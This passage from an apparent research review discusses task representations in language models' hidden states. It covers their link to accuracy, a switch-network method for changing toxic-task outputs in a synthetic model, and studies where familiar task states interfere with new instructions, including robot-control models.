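| Tune first 10 layers | 0.95 | 69.4% | 0.85 | 90.2% |
| Tune last 10 layers | 0.68 | 33.9% | 0.43 | 66.3% |
| Add prompt | 0.97 | 34.4% | 0.90 | 57.2% |

They conclude that better task encoding causes better performance, because tuning the early layers improved both. But prompting separated the tasks even more clearly and raised accuracy far less. On parts of speech, prompting brought decodability close to its maximum but raised accuracy by only 9 points. Tuning the last ten layers raised accuracy by about the same amount without changing decodability.

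Tuning the last ten layers raised accuracy on binary operators by 40 points without improving task decodability. The researchers measured decodability for these tasks at a middle layer, which later layers can't affect, so the score had to stay the same. The gain must come from better use of the information already available or from task information that the measure misses. Tuning the first ten layers may also improve things other than the task information, such as the representation of the digits.

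If the added prompt differs between tasks, its words alone could account for much of the rise in decodability. States would then be close together because they share a prompt, even if the model hadn't worked out how to do the task. The accuracies presumably come from new examples of the tasks used in tuning, so they measure generalisation to new inputs, not new tasks. Together, the four rows suggest that poor separation can limit performance, but that improving it helps only as far as the later layers can carry out the task.

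### Changing one task without damaging others

Clusters might also help a developer change a model's behaviour on some tasks while preserving the rest. Wu and Varshney simulate this in a synthetic model with 50 tasks. Three of the tasks represent toxic behaviour, and each has a healthier counterpart with the same inputs. After normal training, the model has to give the healthier outputs even when it receives the toxic instructions.

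The method keeps the original model fixed and trains only a second output matrix and a small switch network. The switch takes the last token's state in the last layer as input and selects the new matrix for the toxic tasks and the old one for everything else. The training data contain examples of the toxic tasks with their new outputs and a single example from each of the other tasks.

| Method | Accuracy on changed tasks | Drop in accuracy on other tasks |
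|---|---|---|
| Tune the whole model | 1.00 | 0.210 |
| Tune only the output matrix | 1.00 | 0.120 |
| Add a linear switch | 1.00 | 0.087 |
| Add a three-layer switch | 1.00 | 0.080 |

The linear switch does almost as well as the more powerful one, so a flat boundary separates most of the states. If the validation set has about as many prompts as the one in the main experiment, the difference of 0.007 is about two prompts. The remaining damage must come from the switch, because the old output matrix and the states it receives are unchanged. A drop of 0.080 means the better switch sends at least 8% of the other tasks' prompts to the wrong matrix.

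A single example per task can be enough only if other prompts for that task tend to fall on the same side of the boundary, which makes the experiment somewhat relevant to generalisation within known tasks. But the switch only has to distinguish the toxic tasks from the others, so the others need not form separate clusters.

The comparison also favours the switch methods because they receive examples of the other tasks and direct tuning does not. Adding those examples to the tuning data might have prevented some of the forgetting. All the instructions are artificial, the data contain no hard examples, and the developer knows exactly which tasks to change. A toxic request to a real language model can resemble a harmless one much more closely than these instructions resemble each other.

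### When a familiar task gets in the way

Models can do better on a new task when it is close to one they were trained on. *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (2025) compares models tuned on different mixtures of tasks and tests them on language-inference problems, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Performance depended consistently on how close the target was to the tasks in the tuning data. But the researchers based closeness on categories they assigned, so the result doesn't show that nearby hidden states cause the benefit.

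A hidden state that encodes only which known task a sequence belongs to may help little with a new task. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) examines task vectors in a circuit that has memorised its training tasks. These vectors strongly encoded which training task a sequence belonged to, but never significantly encoded the sequence's statistics, which a model would need for an unfamiliar source. This fits Yan and colleagues' finding that small models handle new tasks largely outside the subspace they use for known ones.

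Strong grouping could even do harm if a new instruction puts the model in the state of a familiar but incorrect task. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) documents such failures in models that control robots from images and written instructions. The researchers collected 45 cases in which an instruction elicited the wrong familiar behaviour, and compared the model's internal state in each case with the states of known tasks. The task the robot carried out was the closest match in 34 cases and among the three closest in 43.

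They then inserted the state of another task while the robot was moving. In one model, the robot ended up closer to the other task's object in 109 of 200 attempts, compared with none of 200 controls. The number of attempts in which the robot completed the original task fell from 200 out of 200 to zero, but it never completed the inserted task. The inserted state also contained visual information from elsewhere and cut off access to the current view, which may explain why the robot could start towards the new object but not complete the task.
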